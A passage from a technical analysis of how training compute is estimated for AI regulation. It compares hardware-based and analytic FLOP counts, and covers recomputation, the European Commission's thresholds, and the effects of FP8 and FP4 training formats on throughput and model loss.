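A single utilization percentage also does not apply to all phases of training. When Beam was trained on longer texts after pretraining, its MFU fell to 13.7 percent with a context of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7 percent with 512,000. EngGPT2's later phases ran at 14 percent, then 8 percent, then less.

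Part of the decline in Beam's MFU comes from how Reflection AI defines it, which leaves attention out of the operations per token. This makes a difference of only about 2 percent in pretraining, but it could make a large difference at 512,000 tokens. If every document filled its sequence, attention would take slightly more than $6N$ operations per token, even though most of Beam's layers attend to only the last 512 tokens. Including attention would then raise the MFU from 7.7 percent to about 17 percent. Most real documents are shorter, so the true figure is somewhere between the two.

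Other MFU calculations do include attention. For example, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows the PaLM paper in adding the full attention term, without halving it to account for masking. MFU percentages from different developers are therefore not strictly comparable, and a hardware count includes attention only if the MFU used to calculate it did.

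Utilization is even harder to estimate for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. For Beam, this stage used about 10,500 chips for around four weeks, or 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. Between four and five chips generated text for every one that trained the model. Reflection AI's utilization table has no entry for this stage. If the chips averaged 12 percent of their 16-bit peak, the stage would have added $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and pushed Beam's total over the European threshold of $10^{25}$, because the Commission counts the generation of private training data towards it. A lower average is quite possible, since Ciarfaglia and colleagues report well under 10 percent for EngGPT2's last stages, which they attribute partly to the time spent generating text. Pretraining figures alone are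 therefore not enough to determine whether Beam exceeds the threshold.

### Recomputation

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, because the gradient for a matrix depends on its inputs. Storing these results for every layer takes a lot of memory. Developers who run short of memory store only a few results and recompute the rest when the backward pass needs them.

In full recomputation, the chips repeat the entire forward pass. With $N$ standing for parameters again, the operations per token are

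$$\underbrace{2N}_{\text{forward}} + \underbrace{2N}_{\text{forward again}} + \underbrace{4N}_{\text{backward}} = 8N$$

The chips therefore perform $8ND$ operations, 1.33 times the analytic count of $6ND$. A run with an MFU of 30 percent would have an HFU of 40 percent.

Scher and Thiergart illustrate a larger gap in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In their example, an operator declares a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ because of heavy recomputation. Repeating every forward pass once would only bring the total to $1.33 \times 10^{25}$. To reach $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, the chips would also have to repeat half of the forward work a second time or do other redundant work, so the example is better read as an upper limit than a typical case.

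Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave recomputation out of declared compute. The Forum excludes it because the extra operations only replace information that the chips could have stored. Chips with more memory would have produced the same model without these operations.

Raw logs of the operations performed include recomputation and any steps the run later lost in a restart. Converting such a log into declared compute requires knowing how much the chips recomputed in each phase, since the amount can change within one model's training. Beam's pretraining used no such recomputation, while its reinforcement learning on long texts used full recomputation.

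A provider who forgot to subtract full recomputation would declare $8ND$ instead of the true $6ND$. The error would be 25 percent of the reported estimate, which is within the margin the Commission's guidelines allow. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the error would be 33 percent, just outside that margin.

### How well the two counts agree

With a correctly averaged MFU, the two counts agree automatically. Suppose a run processes $D$ tokens in $L$ seconds, and each token requires $c$ operations. Its average MFU is $Dc/(LNH)$, where $N$ is again the number of chips. Putting this into the Commission's formula gives

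$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot \frac{Dc}{LNH} = Dc$$

The number of chips, the time and the peak all cancel out, leaving the number of tokens times the operations per token, which is the analytic count. The choice of peak therefore does not affect the result, as long as the developer uses the same peak for the MFU and the formula.

If a developer understates the number of tokens, the MFU calculated from it falls in proportion, and both counts are too low by the same factor. The hardware count is an independent check only when the utilization comes from another source, such as a log of operations performed or an outsider's estimate.

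Erben and colleagues compared the two counts for 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression of one on the other had an $R^2$ of 0.897. The high $R^2$ means that models with a large hardware count also tend to have a large analytic count, but it doesn't mean that the two counts are close. $R^2$ would be 1 even if every hardware count were exactly ten times the analytic count.

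The average and the standard deviation are more informative. If the counts differ by a factor of 1.4 and the lower one is correct, a provider that reports the higher one is off by 29 percent of the reported count, just within the Commission's margin. If the higher count is correct and the provider reports the lower one, the error is 40 percent, which is outside the margin. One standard deviation above the average, the ratio is 2.08. Erben and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, which is hard to reconcile with this spread.

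A true average MFU would make the counts agree, so most of the spread must come from utilization figures that don't match the hours, from recomputation, or from different treatments of attention and later training phases. Applying Beam's average MFU to all 21.9 days, ignoring the downtime, happens to give the same ratio of 1.4.

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both counts and that regulators compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If the lower count is $a$ and the higher one is $1.4a$, the mean is

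$$\sqrt{a \times 1.4a} \approx 1.18a$$

which is about 18 percent from either count. (Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake. For a factor of 1.4 the two means are almost the same.) Averaging would help if the two counts erred at random in both directions. But downtime and recomputation both push the hardware count up, and in such a case the average is worse than the analytic count alone. Reporting both counts is still worthwhile, because a large gap tells the regulator to ask questions. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

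Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware count partly for confidentiality. They also argue that it is simple and works for any technique, including those that run a model forward many times for each update. The Frontier Model Forum accepts both methods but calls the formula based on the model's design "more precise and often preferable".

The Forum is right about accuracy, since a hardware count is only as accurate as its utilization figure, and the best such figure is itself calculated from the analytic count. Erben and colleagues' argument about confidentiality is stronger, because a developer who discloses chip-hours, peak throughput and MFU reveals the product of parameters and tokens but neither number separately.

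Erben and colleagues also acknowledge practical limits to hardware counts. They can't separate the operations of two programs that share a chip, so a rule that excludes some techniques is difficult to apply. They also miss work done on someone else's hardware, for example when a developer pays to use another company's model. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every 30 minutes. This makes logs for each chip so unwieldy that Erben and colleagues suggest regulators accept averages.

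### The Commission's Model H

The Commission estimated two of the eight models behind its $10^{23}$ criterion from hardware. It assumed 50 percent utilization for both, which is higher than any figure in the table of large runs above. One of them, Model B, generates images and took 200,000 hours to train on A100 chips. The Commission estimates its training compute at about $10^{23}$ FLOP, but the estimate would fall below the criterion if utilization were under 46 percent.

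Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the calculation is

$$370{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.5 = 6.6 \times 10^{23}$$

The Commission gives this as $6.5 \times 10^{23}$, the highest figure of the eight.

The size, the chips and the hours appear to match Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. This identification is an inference, because the Commission doesn't name the model. If it is correct, Model H has about 1.23 billion parameters and Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the analytic count is

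$$6 \times 1.23 \times 10^9 \times 9 \times 10^{12} = 6.6 \times 10^{22}$$

That is a tenth of the Commission's figure, and only the Commission's figure is above $10^{23}$. Attention adds some compute for a model this narrow, but far less than a factor of ten. If the chips did nothing except train this model, their average MFU was 5 percent.

The gap might be explained by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger teacher model. The teacher's forward pass over the training text takes two operations per teacher parameter for each token, so running a large teacher can easily take more operations than the small model's own training.

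Suppose the teachers were Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Running the smaller one over all 9 trillion tokens takes $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which raises the total to $2.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and leaves most of the gap unexplained. Running the larger one over all the tokens takes $1.26 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Together with the training itself, this is slightly more than the chips could have done in the reported hours, even at their full 16-bit peak. But if the larger teacher had processed a little under half of the tokens, the total would match the Commission's estimate.

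Distillation could therefore account for the whole difference, but only if the reported hours include the teacher's work. Developers can also run the teacher beforehand and store its predictions, and those hours may then be recorded separately. Utilization well below 50 percent could also explain the difference, and both explanations could be true.

Even with full records, whether Model H exceeds $10^{23}$ would depend on whether the teacher's forward passes count. Erben and colleagues would include them. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher, but doesn't list the compute used to run one among its exclusions. For models below the systemic-risk class, it counts operations "directly contributing to parameter updates". This probably covers the teacher's forward passes, because the small model is updated to match the teacher's predictions. If so, a teacher with 8 billion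 parameters running over all the text would be enough to move Model H from below $10^{23}$ to above it.

If $6ND$ is the right count, averaging the two counts would still misclassify the model. The geometric mean of $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ and $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ is $2.1 \times 10^{23}$, and the harmonic mean is $1.2 \times 10^{23}$, both above the criterion. The criterion doesn't depend on Model H, since five of the Commission's other examples, all analytic counts, lie between $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ and $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

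## Training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats

A hardware count assumes that each run uses one number format and takes the peak throughput for that format. When developers report training a model in FP8 or FP4, they mean that most of its matrix multiplications took inputs in that format. The rest of the run uses 16 or 32 bits, which limits the speedup and makes it harder to choose the peak for the formula.

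### One layer in low precision

Each of the three multiplications counted earlier, one forward and two backward, combines two of three sets of numbers, which are the weights (the parameters in the matrix), the activations (the layer's inputs) and the gradient for the layer's outputs. In low-precision training, the software quantizes both factors, meaning it rounds them to an 8-bit or 4-bit format, just before each multiplication. The chip adds up the products in a longer format and outputs the result in BF16 or FP32.

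Two published training runs illustrate how much stays in longer formats. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in FP8. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4.

| Part of the training | DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia's 12B model |
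|---|---|---|
| The three multiplications | FP8 | NVFP4 in 84% of linear layers, BF16 in 16% |
| Adding up the products | FP32, with short partial sums in fewer bits | FP32 |
| Comparing tokens in attention | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 |
| Embeddings, output matrix, normalization | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master copy of the weights | FP32 | FP32 |
| Optimizer's running averages | BF16 | FP32 |

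The software applies updates to an FP32 master copy of the weights and derives the 8-bit or 4-bit weights from it, because single updates are tiny and can be lost to rounding in lower-precision formats. Between 1 and 2, for example, BF16 values are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1 rounds back to 1 every time. In FP32, a thousand such updates bring the weight to 2. The optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, also keeps running averages of past gradients. DeepSeek stored these in BF16 and observed no harm.

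Adding up products can also lose precision. One output number can be the sum of thousands of products, and a small product can be rounded away when the chip adds it to a large total. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. The H800's FP8 circuits keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent, so DeepSeek moved the partial sum to FP32 after every 128 products.

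Most of this high-precision work adds little to a FLOP count. The optimizer performs a few operations per parameter at each step, whereas the matrix multiplications take six operations per parameter for every token, and Nvidia's 12B run processed about 6 million tokens per step. Attention and the output matrix are exceptions because they involve matrix multiplications that stay in the higher-precision format.

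### Making four bits work

Besides more precise summation, DeepSeek's main addition to FP8 training was finer scaling, with one scale factor for every 128 activations and one for every 128-by-128 block of weights. FP4 training needs more such measures because the format has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips support two formats built on these values, MXFP4 and NVFP4. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 numbers a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 an FP8 scale, which can also lie between powers of two. Suppose the largest number in a block is 7.5. NVFP4 can bring it down to 6 with a scale of exactly 1.25, while MXFP4 has to use 2 to keep it within range. Each entry below gives the scaled number, the nearest value on the grid and the number that comes back:

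| Original | NVFP4, scale 1.25 | MXFP4, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 6 → 6 → 7.5 | 3.75 → 4 → 8 |
| 2.4 | 1.92 → 2 → 2.5 | 1.2 → 1 → 2 |
| −1.1 | −0.88 → −1 → −1.25 | −0.55 → −0.5 → −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 → 0.5 → 0.625 | 0.2 → 0 → 0 |

NVFP4 is more accurate than MXFP4 for three of the four numbers, and MXFP4 rounds the smallest to zero. NVFP4's FP8 scale has a narrower range than MXFP4's scale, so NVFP4 also needs an FP32 scale for the whole matrix. Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, a Huawei study, that NVFP4 training diverged without this extra scale, whichever of the other techniques they added.

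Blocks cause another problem in the backward pass. They run along the direction in which the chip sums products, and the backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix. The same weight then falls into a different block and may round to a different value, so the gradient doesn't quite match the function the forward pass computed. Nvidia solves this by giving each 16-by-16 square of weights a single scale, which stays the same when the matrix is transposed.

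Stochastic rounding picks one of the two representable values on either side of a number at random, with the nearer one more likely. It rounds 2.4 to 2 with a probability of 60 percent and to 3 with a probability of 40 percent, so the average is 2.4. Rounding to the nearest value always turns 2.4 into 2, and errors in the same direction add up over many steps. It also always turns a gradient of 0.1 into zero, while stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five. Nvidia found stochastic rounding essential for gradients but harmful in the forward pass, where the larger individual errors outweigh the benefit.

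**Hadamard rotation.** A single large number forces a large scale on its whole block. To prevent this, the software can first multiply the block by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. A block with one 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers of size 4, so the largest value falls by a factor of four and the scale falls with it. If the software rotates both factors of a multiplication in the same way, the rotations cancel in the product. Nvidia rotates only the factors used to compute the weight gradients, and it flips signs at random so that the rotation breaks up regular patterns in the data.

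**Layers in BF16.** Nvidia also found that training diverges if every linear layer is in NVFP4, and that the last few layers are the most sensitive. It recommends keeping about 15 percent of the network in higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested whether better rounding makes this unnecessary. Their recipe replaces stochastic rounding with a less noisy method that combines random rotations with corrected scales. It also scales the largest number in each block to either 6 or 4, because the gap between those values is the widest on the grid. An 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in four bits still diverged after 300 billion tokens.

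Taghian and colleagues trained every linear layer except the output matrix in four bits, but for only 50 billion tokens, so their runs may have ended before this failure could appear. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. For now, the safest assumption is that a long 4-bit run contains a substantial amount of 16-bit arithmetic.

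### Peak throughput by format

Nvidia's data sheets imply the following peaks for dense arithmetic, in units of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per chip:

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 | NVFP4 relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | not supported | – |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 4 times |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 6 times |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 8.75 times |

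The figures for Rubin come directly from Nvidia's sheet for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The figures for the other racks need more careful reading. Nvidia lists 720 petaflops in FP8 and 360 in BF16 for 72 GB200 chips, but these figures apparently assume sparsity, meaning that the chip skips half of the multiplications. The dense figures are half as large. Their ratio matches *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, which puts FP8 at twice the speed of BF16 on both Blackwell chips.

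For the GB300, Nvidia gives the same 720 in FP8 and a dense FP4 figure of 1,080. Since dense FP4 is three times as fast as dense FP8 on this chip, the dense FP8 figure should be 360. But Nvidia's page for the DGX GB300, a system with the same 72 chips, labels the 720 "without sparsity". That is almost certainly a mistake, and anyone who multiplied it by an assumed utilization would count twice as many operations as the chips performed. (Reflection AI used 2.25 instead of 2.5 for the GB300's BF16 peak, but the peak cancels out of its hardware count.)

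As a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles a chip's peak speed. This held for the H100, but Rubin's peak is 4.4 times as high at 8 bits as at 16. A treaty that capped clusters at $10^{19}$ FLOP/s would allow 2,500 Rubin chips per cluster if it counted their BF16 (16-bit) speed, but only 285 if it counted their NVFP4 (4-bit) speed.

### From the data sheet to the whole run

The layers that stay in BF16 put a ceiling on the gain. If a share $f$ of the multiplication work moves to a format that is $s$ times as fast, the multiplications as a whole speed up by

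$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If work that took 15 percent of the original time stays in BF16 and the rest runs $s = 4$ times as fast, the total time falls to $0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36$ of the original, a speedup of 2.8. The speedup could not exceed 6.7 however fast the 4-bit format was.

Attention and the output matrix further reduce the share of compute that can run in four bits. Taghian and colleagues calculate that the other linear layers account for 77 percent of the compute in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. If 15 percent of the compute in those layers stays in BF16, only 65 percent of the model's total runs in four bits.

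| Chip | Everything in NVFP4 | 15% in BF16 | Llama 3 8B, with attention and output also in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| GB300 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Rubin | 8.75 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The last column rises slowly because the BF16 work already takes most of the time at these speeds. Mixture-of-experts models can gain more. In Qwen3-MoE-30B, the linear layers make up 96 percent of the compute, and the same calculation gives 3.1 on a GB300.

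These figures cover only the multiplications. Suppose multiplications take 60 percent of each step in a BF16 run, and communication, memory traffic and waiting take the rest. If the time for the rest stays the same, the GB200's speedup of 2.0 shrinks to 1.4 for the whole run. A developer who had 40 percent utilization in BF16 would then report 14 percent of the NVFP4 peak, although the run is faster. Short formats can also make the other parts of the step somewhat faster. DeepSeek, for instance, halved the data it sent to the experts by sending it in FP8.

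Quantization takes time too. On the chips DeepSeek used, applying the scale factors meant moving partial results between two kinds of circuit, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists as a hardware limitation. Blackwell chips apply the scale factors inside the multiplication circuits, but NVFP4's matrix-wide scale still requires reading the whole matrix from memory an extra time to find its largest value.

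A log of every operation the chip executes includes the rotations, and $6ND$ doesn't, but the difference is tiny. Rotating numbers in groups of 16 by ordinary matrix multiplication takes 32 operations per number. For the 16,384 by 53,248 matrix in Llama 3.1 405B, rotating the activations and output gradients adds 2.2 million operations per token to the 5.2 billion that the three multiplications take, or 0.04 percent. Full recomputation of activations, by comparison, adds 33 percent. The total therefore needs no correction for rotations, even where they slow the run noticeably.

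Measured speedups for whole training runs are harder to find than peak figures. Nvidia's NVFP4 paper covers accuracy but not running speed. In its sheet for the Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia says training will need a quarter of the chips that a GB200 system needs, but this is a projection for a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, and it combines the effects of arithmetic, memory and networking. DeepSeek-V3 was an actual run, but there is no BF16 run of the same model to compare it with.

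### DeepSeek-V3 at 35 and 17 percent

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. The analytic count is

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} = 3.29 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Dividing by the time gives the average speed of one chip:

$$\frac{3.29 \times 10^{24}}{2.664 \times 10^6 \times 3{,}600} = 3.43 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

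The H800 has a BF16 peak of about 989 trillion operations per second and an FP8 peak of twice that. DeepSeek therefore achieved 35 percent of the BF16 peak, or 17 percent of the FP8 peak.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report higher percentages because they include attention. They give two speeds, one counting half the computation in masked attention and the other counting all of it. They measure both against the BF16 peak, although the run used FP8.

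| What the count includes | Operations per token | FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6N$ only | 222 billion | 343 trillion | 35% | 17% |
| Attention by half | 250 billion | 385 trillion | 39% | 19% |
| Attention in full | about 281 billion | 432 trillion | 44% | 22% |

The rows are consistent with each other. Going from half to full attention adds about 31 billion operations per token, and subtracting the same amount from 250 billion leaves 219 billion, which is $6N$ to within rounding.

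All six percentages describe the same run, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. If an inspector applied the published 39 percent to the FP8 peak, because the developer says the model was trained in FP8, the hardware count would be $7.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP instead of $3.7 \times 10^{24}$. An inspector with no published percentage might assume a figure in the usual range of 20 to 60 percent. With the FP8 peak, that gives between $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.14 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the upper end is over the European threshold. An inspector therefore can't interpret a utilization percentage unless the developer states which format's peak it is based on.

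Strictly speaking, neither peak fits, because attention ran in BF16. It accounts for about 12 percent of the 250 billion operations. A chip that always ran at the right peak for each part would average

$$\frac{1}{0.88/1{,}978 + 0.12/989} \approx 1{,}770$$

trillion operations per second, and DeepSeek's chips reached 22 percent of that. This is the fairest measure of how well the run used its hardware, but calculating it requires a breakdown of operations by format. A declared total doesn't need it, because the peak cancels out.

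DeepSeek's chips ran no faster in FP8 than Meta's did in 16-bit training of Llama 3.1 405B, which reached 38 to 43 percent of the same BF16 peak. A doubled peak evidently doesn't guarantee a higher speed than a good 16-bit run. FP8 may still have sped up DeepSeek's training, because mixture-of-experts models usually have lower utilization and the H800's links between chips within a server have less than half the bandwidth of the H100's. DeepSeek's chips spent about 10 percent of each training step waiting for other chips.

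The chip-hours published for DeepSeek-V3 may also leave out downtime, because DeepSeek may have calculated them from its steady training speed instead of taking them from a log. The technical report gives 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the published 2.664 million. The daily speed that Zhao and colleagues measured on 2,048 chips gives almost the same total. The technical report mentions no return to an earlier saved state, but Reflection AI lost about a quarter of its time in training Beam. Billing records for DeepSeek-V3 could well contain more hours than DeepSeek published.

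### Choosing a peak for mixed uses

For a run in a single format, Erben and colleagues advise using that format's peak. They recommend using the smallest format's peak when jobs in different formats share chips, such as 16-bit training alongside FP8 inference (running a finished model), because utilization logs don't separate the jobs. They accept that this may overestimate compute, but expect such sharing to be rare in frontier training.

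On an H100, the advice can at most double the count, but on newer chips the error can be much larger. Suppose a developer uses $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train a model in BF16 on Rubin chips that also run another model in NVFP4. If an inspector applies the training job's utilization, measured against the BF16 peak, to the NVFP4 peak, the count comes to $1.75 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The model then appears to be well over the European threshold, although it used only a fifth of that compute. Errors of that size would put many models on a regulator's list by mistake. It is better to record how long the chips spent on each format and apply each format's peak to those hours, and to use the smallest format's peak only if the developer kept no such record.

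Extending the advice to a single run that mixes formats would also be a mistake. Nvidia suggests switching from NVFP4 to BF16 towards the end of training to reduce the remaining loss gap. If a GB300 ran the last fifth of the operations in BF16 and reached the same share of peak in both formats, that fifth would take 60 percent of the total time. Applying the NVFP4 peak to all the hours would then double the count. The developer can avoid this by counting the NVFP4 and BF16 periods separately, as under the Commission's rule for a changing number of chips.

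### Who trains in short formats

DeepSeek-V3 was the first open-source large model trained in FP8, according to Zhao and colleagues. By 2025 Nvidia called FP8 training "widely adopted" and used an FP8 run as the baseline for its 12B model. Four-bit training has since moved beyond small trials. Agrusa and colleagues, from Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. They leave open whether their findings hold for larger production runs.

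Huawei is developing its own 4-bit format, HiFloat4, for its Ascend chips. Each block of 64 numbers has one scale for the whole block, one for each group of eight and one for each group of four. Including the scales, the format takes 4.5 bits per number, the same as NVFP4. Taghian and colleagues trained three models with it, the largest with 30 billion parameters. HiFloat4 worked without any of the techniques described above, but it worked best with rotation alone. Stochastic rounding made it worse.

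No Ascend chip can yet multiply in HiFloat4. Taghian and colleagues rounded the numbers to four bits and then did the arithmetic in BF16, which gives the same losses as real 4-bit hardware would, but without the speedup. A hardware count for these runs has to use the BF16 peak, even though Huawei describes them as 4-bit training. To choose the peak, an inspector therefore needs to know which format the chip multiplied in, as well as the name of the training method.

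Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) reports that FP16, an older 16-bit format, and BF16 each took around three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that FP8 could be standard by about 2028 and that 4-bit training might follow.

That date looks more likely to be too late than too early. Nvidia sells the chips, which is a reason to discount its description "widely adopted", but the incentive to switch is growing. A developer who stays with BF16 gives up half of the FP8 peak throughput on an H100 and more than three quarters of it on a Rubin. Nvidia also published its 4-bit training run of 10 trillion tokens in the same year as the projection, before FP8 had become standard.

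Public records of number formats probably lag behind practice. Epoch AI notes that the first models trained in a new format tend to be among the largest of their year, and that many high-profile developers now publish little about training. It could establish the format for only 272 of the 837 notable models it examined. For the other 565, an outsider estimating compute from hardware would have to guess which of the chip's peak speeds to use.

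## What low precision costs in model quality

Rounding errors in 8-bit or 4-bit training can leave a model with a higher loss than the same model trained in BF16. The larger this gap, the more an equal operation count overstates what the low-precision model has learned.

### Bits as missing parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, in precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that a model trained with $P$ bits reaches about the same loss as a smaller model trained at full precision. The size of that smaller model is the effective number of parameters:

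$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma}\right)^3$$

The constant $\gamma$ measures how sensitive training is to rounding. The formula has a cube because rounding the weights, the activations and the intermediate results that attention stores each causes a separate reduction. Substituting $N_{\text{eff}}$ for $N$ in the usual formula for loss gives the loss of the low-precision run.

The formula implies a best precision. Suppose, as Kumar and colleagues do, that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its bits. At a fixed compute budget, using 1 percent more bits then means using 1 percent fewer parameters. It also raises the effective share of each remaining parameter by $3x/(e^x - 1)$ percent, where $x = P/\gamma$. These effects cancel when $e^x = 1 + 3x$, or $x \approx 1.9$. The compute budget doesn't appear in this condition, so the best precision is the same for small and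 large runs. Kumar and colleagues estimate it at 7 to 8 bits.

That optimum corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 3.9, at which 95 percent of the parameters are effective at 16 bits, 66 percent at 8 bits and 26 percent at 4 bits. A 4-bit model would therefore have to be almost four times as large as a 16-bit one to match it. If a developer fixes the model's size, the best precision does rise, roughly with the logarithm of compute, because on a long run the shortage of effective parameters limits the model more than the shortage of data.

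These experiments differ from current practice in ways that make 4-bit training look worse than it is. The largest model in the fit had 220 million parameters. Kumar and colleagues rounded mainly to integer formats, and only in the forward pass. When they tested floating-point formats on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, the optimal precision was again about 7 to 8 bits, but the losses were lower than the formula predicted, especially at 4 bits.

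Large runs confirm that the formula overestimates how much low precision raises the loss. With the effective shares above, the refitted loss formula from *Chinchilla Scaling* predicts that a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens will have a loss about 3 percent higher in 4-bit than in 8-bit training. Nvidia made that comparison and found an increase about half as large.

### Loss gaps in large runs

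Nvidia trained its 12-billion-parameter model once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the NVFP4 loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 loss while the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was constant. Nvidia lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of training, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5 percent. Because the baseline is an FP8 run, these percentages don't include any increase in loss from using FP8 instead of a higher precision.

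Nvidia also ran a smaller comparison against BF16, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The model's final loss was about 1.5 percent higher in NVFP4 than in BF16, and about 2.5 percent higher in MXFP4.

Agrusa and colleagues later used an improved recipe to bring the NVFP4 gap for an 8-billion-parameter model below 1.2 percent, again over 1 trillion tokens. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, the gap was below 0.81 percent. With Nvidia's original recipe, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. They also trained each model three times with the original recipe to measure chance variation. The final losses differed by less than 0.07 percent, so the gaps are far too large to be noise.

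Both runs kept the last 15 percent of the layers in BF16 as a precaution against the divergence described earlier. Other evidence on these layers is mixed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after 160 billion tokens. The loss was 0.87 percent above BF16 when the last four blocks of layers stayed in BF16, and 1.34 percent above it when they did not. Each figure comes from a single batch, and the runs ended well before the 300 billion tokens at which Agrusa and colleagues saw divergence.

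*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a much longer run, in which a model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without keeping its first or last layers in BF16. The design keeps the model's internal vectors at a fixed magnitude, which may prevent the outliers that make 4-bit rounding coarse. Whether a long run needs 16-bit layers probably depends on the architecture.

In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, traced part of the gap to the uneven spacing of values in the 4-bit grid. For example, all numbers between 1.75 and 2.5 round to 2, although their average is 2.125 if they are spread evenly. Rounding therefore shrinks numbers slightly on average, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Their recipe, UFP4, uses evenly spaced values and rotates the inputs of all three multiplications.

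| Ant Group model | Gap to BF16 with the uneven grid | Gap to BF16 with UFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, dense | 1.26% | 0.97% |
| 7.9 billion, mixture-of-experts | 2.36% | 1.85% |
| 124 billion, mixture-of-experts | 1.73% | 1.39% |

UFP4 was better at every size, but it did not eliminate the gap at any of them. Current 4-bit hardware is designed mainly for the uneven grid, so developers can't yet count on UFP4 running at full speed.

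*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest of these runs, in which Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The run's analytic count is $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about two thirds of the European threshold. For comparison, Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second model in BF16 from the start. By the end of this extra training, the NVFP4 run's loss was about 0.3 percent above that of the first two copies.

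The third copy ended only 0.03 percent better than the NVFP4 run, but both were diverging by then, so this says little about precision. (Switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, which suggests that the 4-bit format did not cause it.)

The 0.3 percent gap is the smallest in any of these runs, and it is probably an underestimate. Each copy started from weights that had already been trained in 4-bit precision on trillions of tokens, and 74 billion tokens may not be enough to reverse the loss in quality. The first two copies were also made before Nvidia began lowering the learning rate, which is when the gap widened for the 12-billion-parameter model. Nvidia also kept more of this model in higher precision, including the matrices that feed attention.

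| Model | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia 8B, 1 trillion tokens, original recipe | BF16 | 1.5% |
| Nvidia 8B, 1 trillion tokens, improved recipe | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Nvidia 30B mixture-of-experts, 1 trillion tokens, improved recipe | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Nvidia 12B, 10 trillion tokens | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
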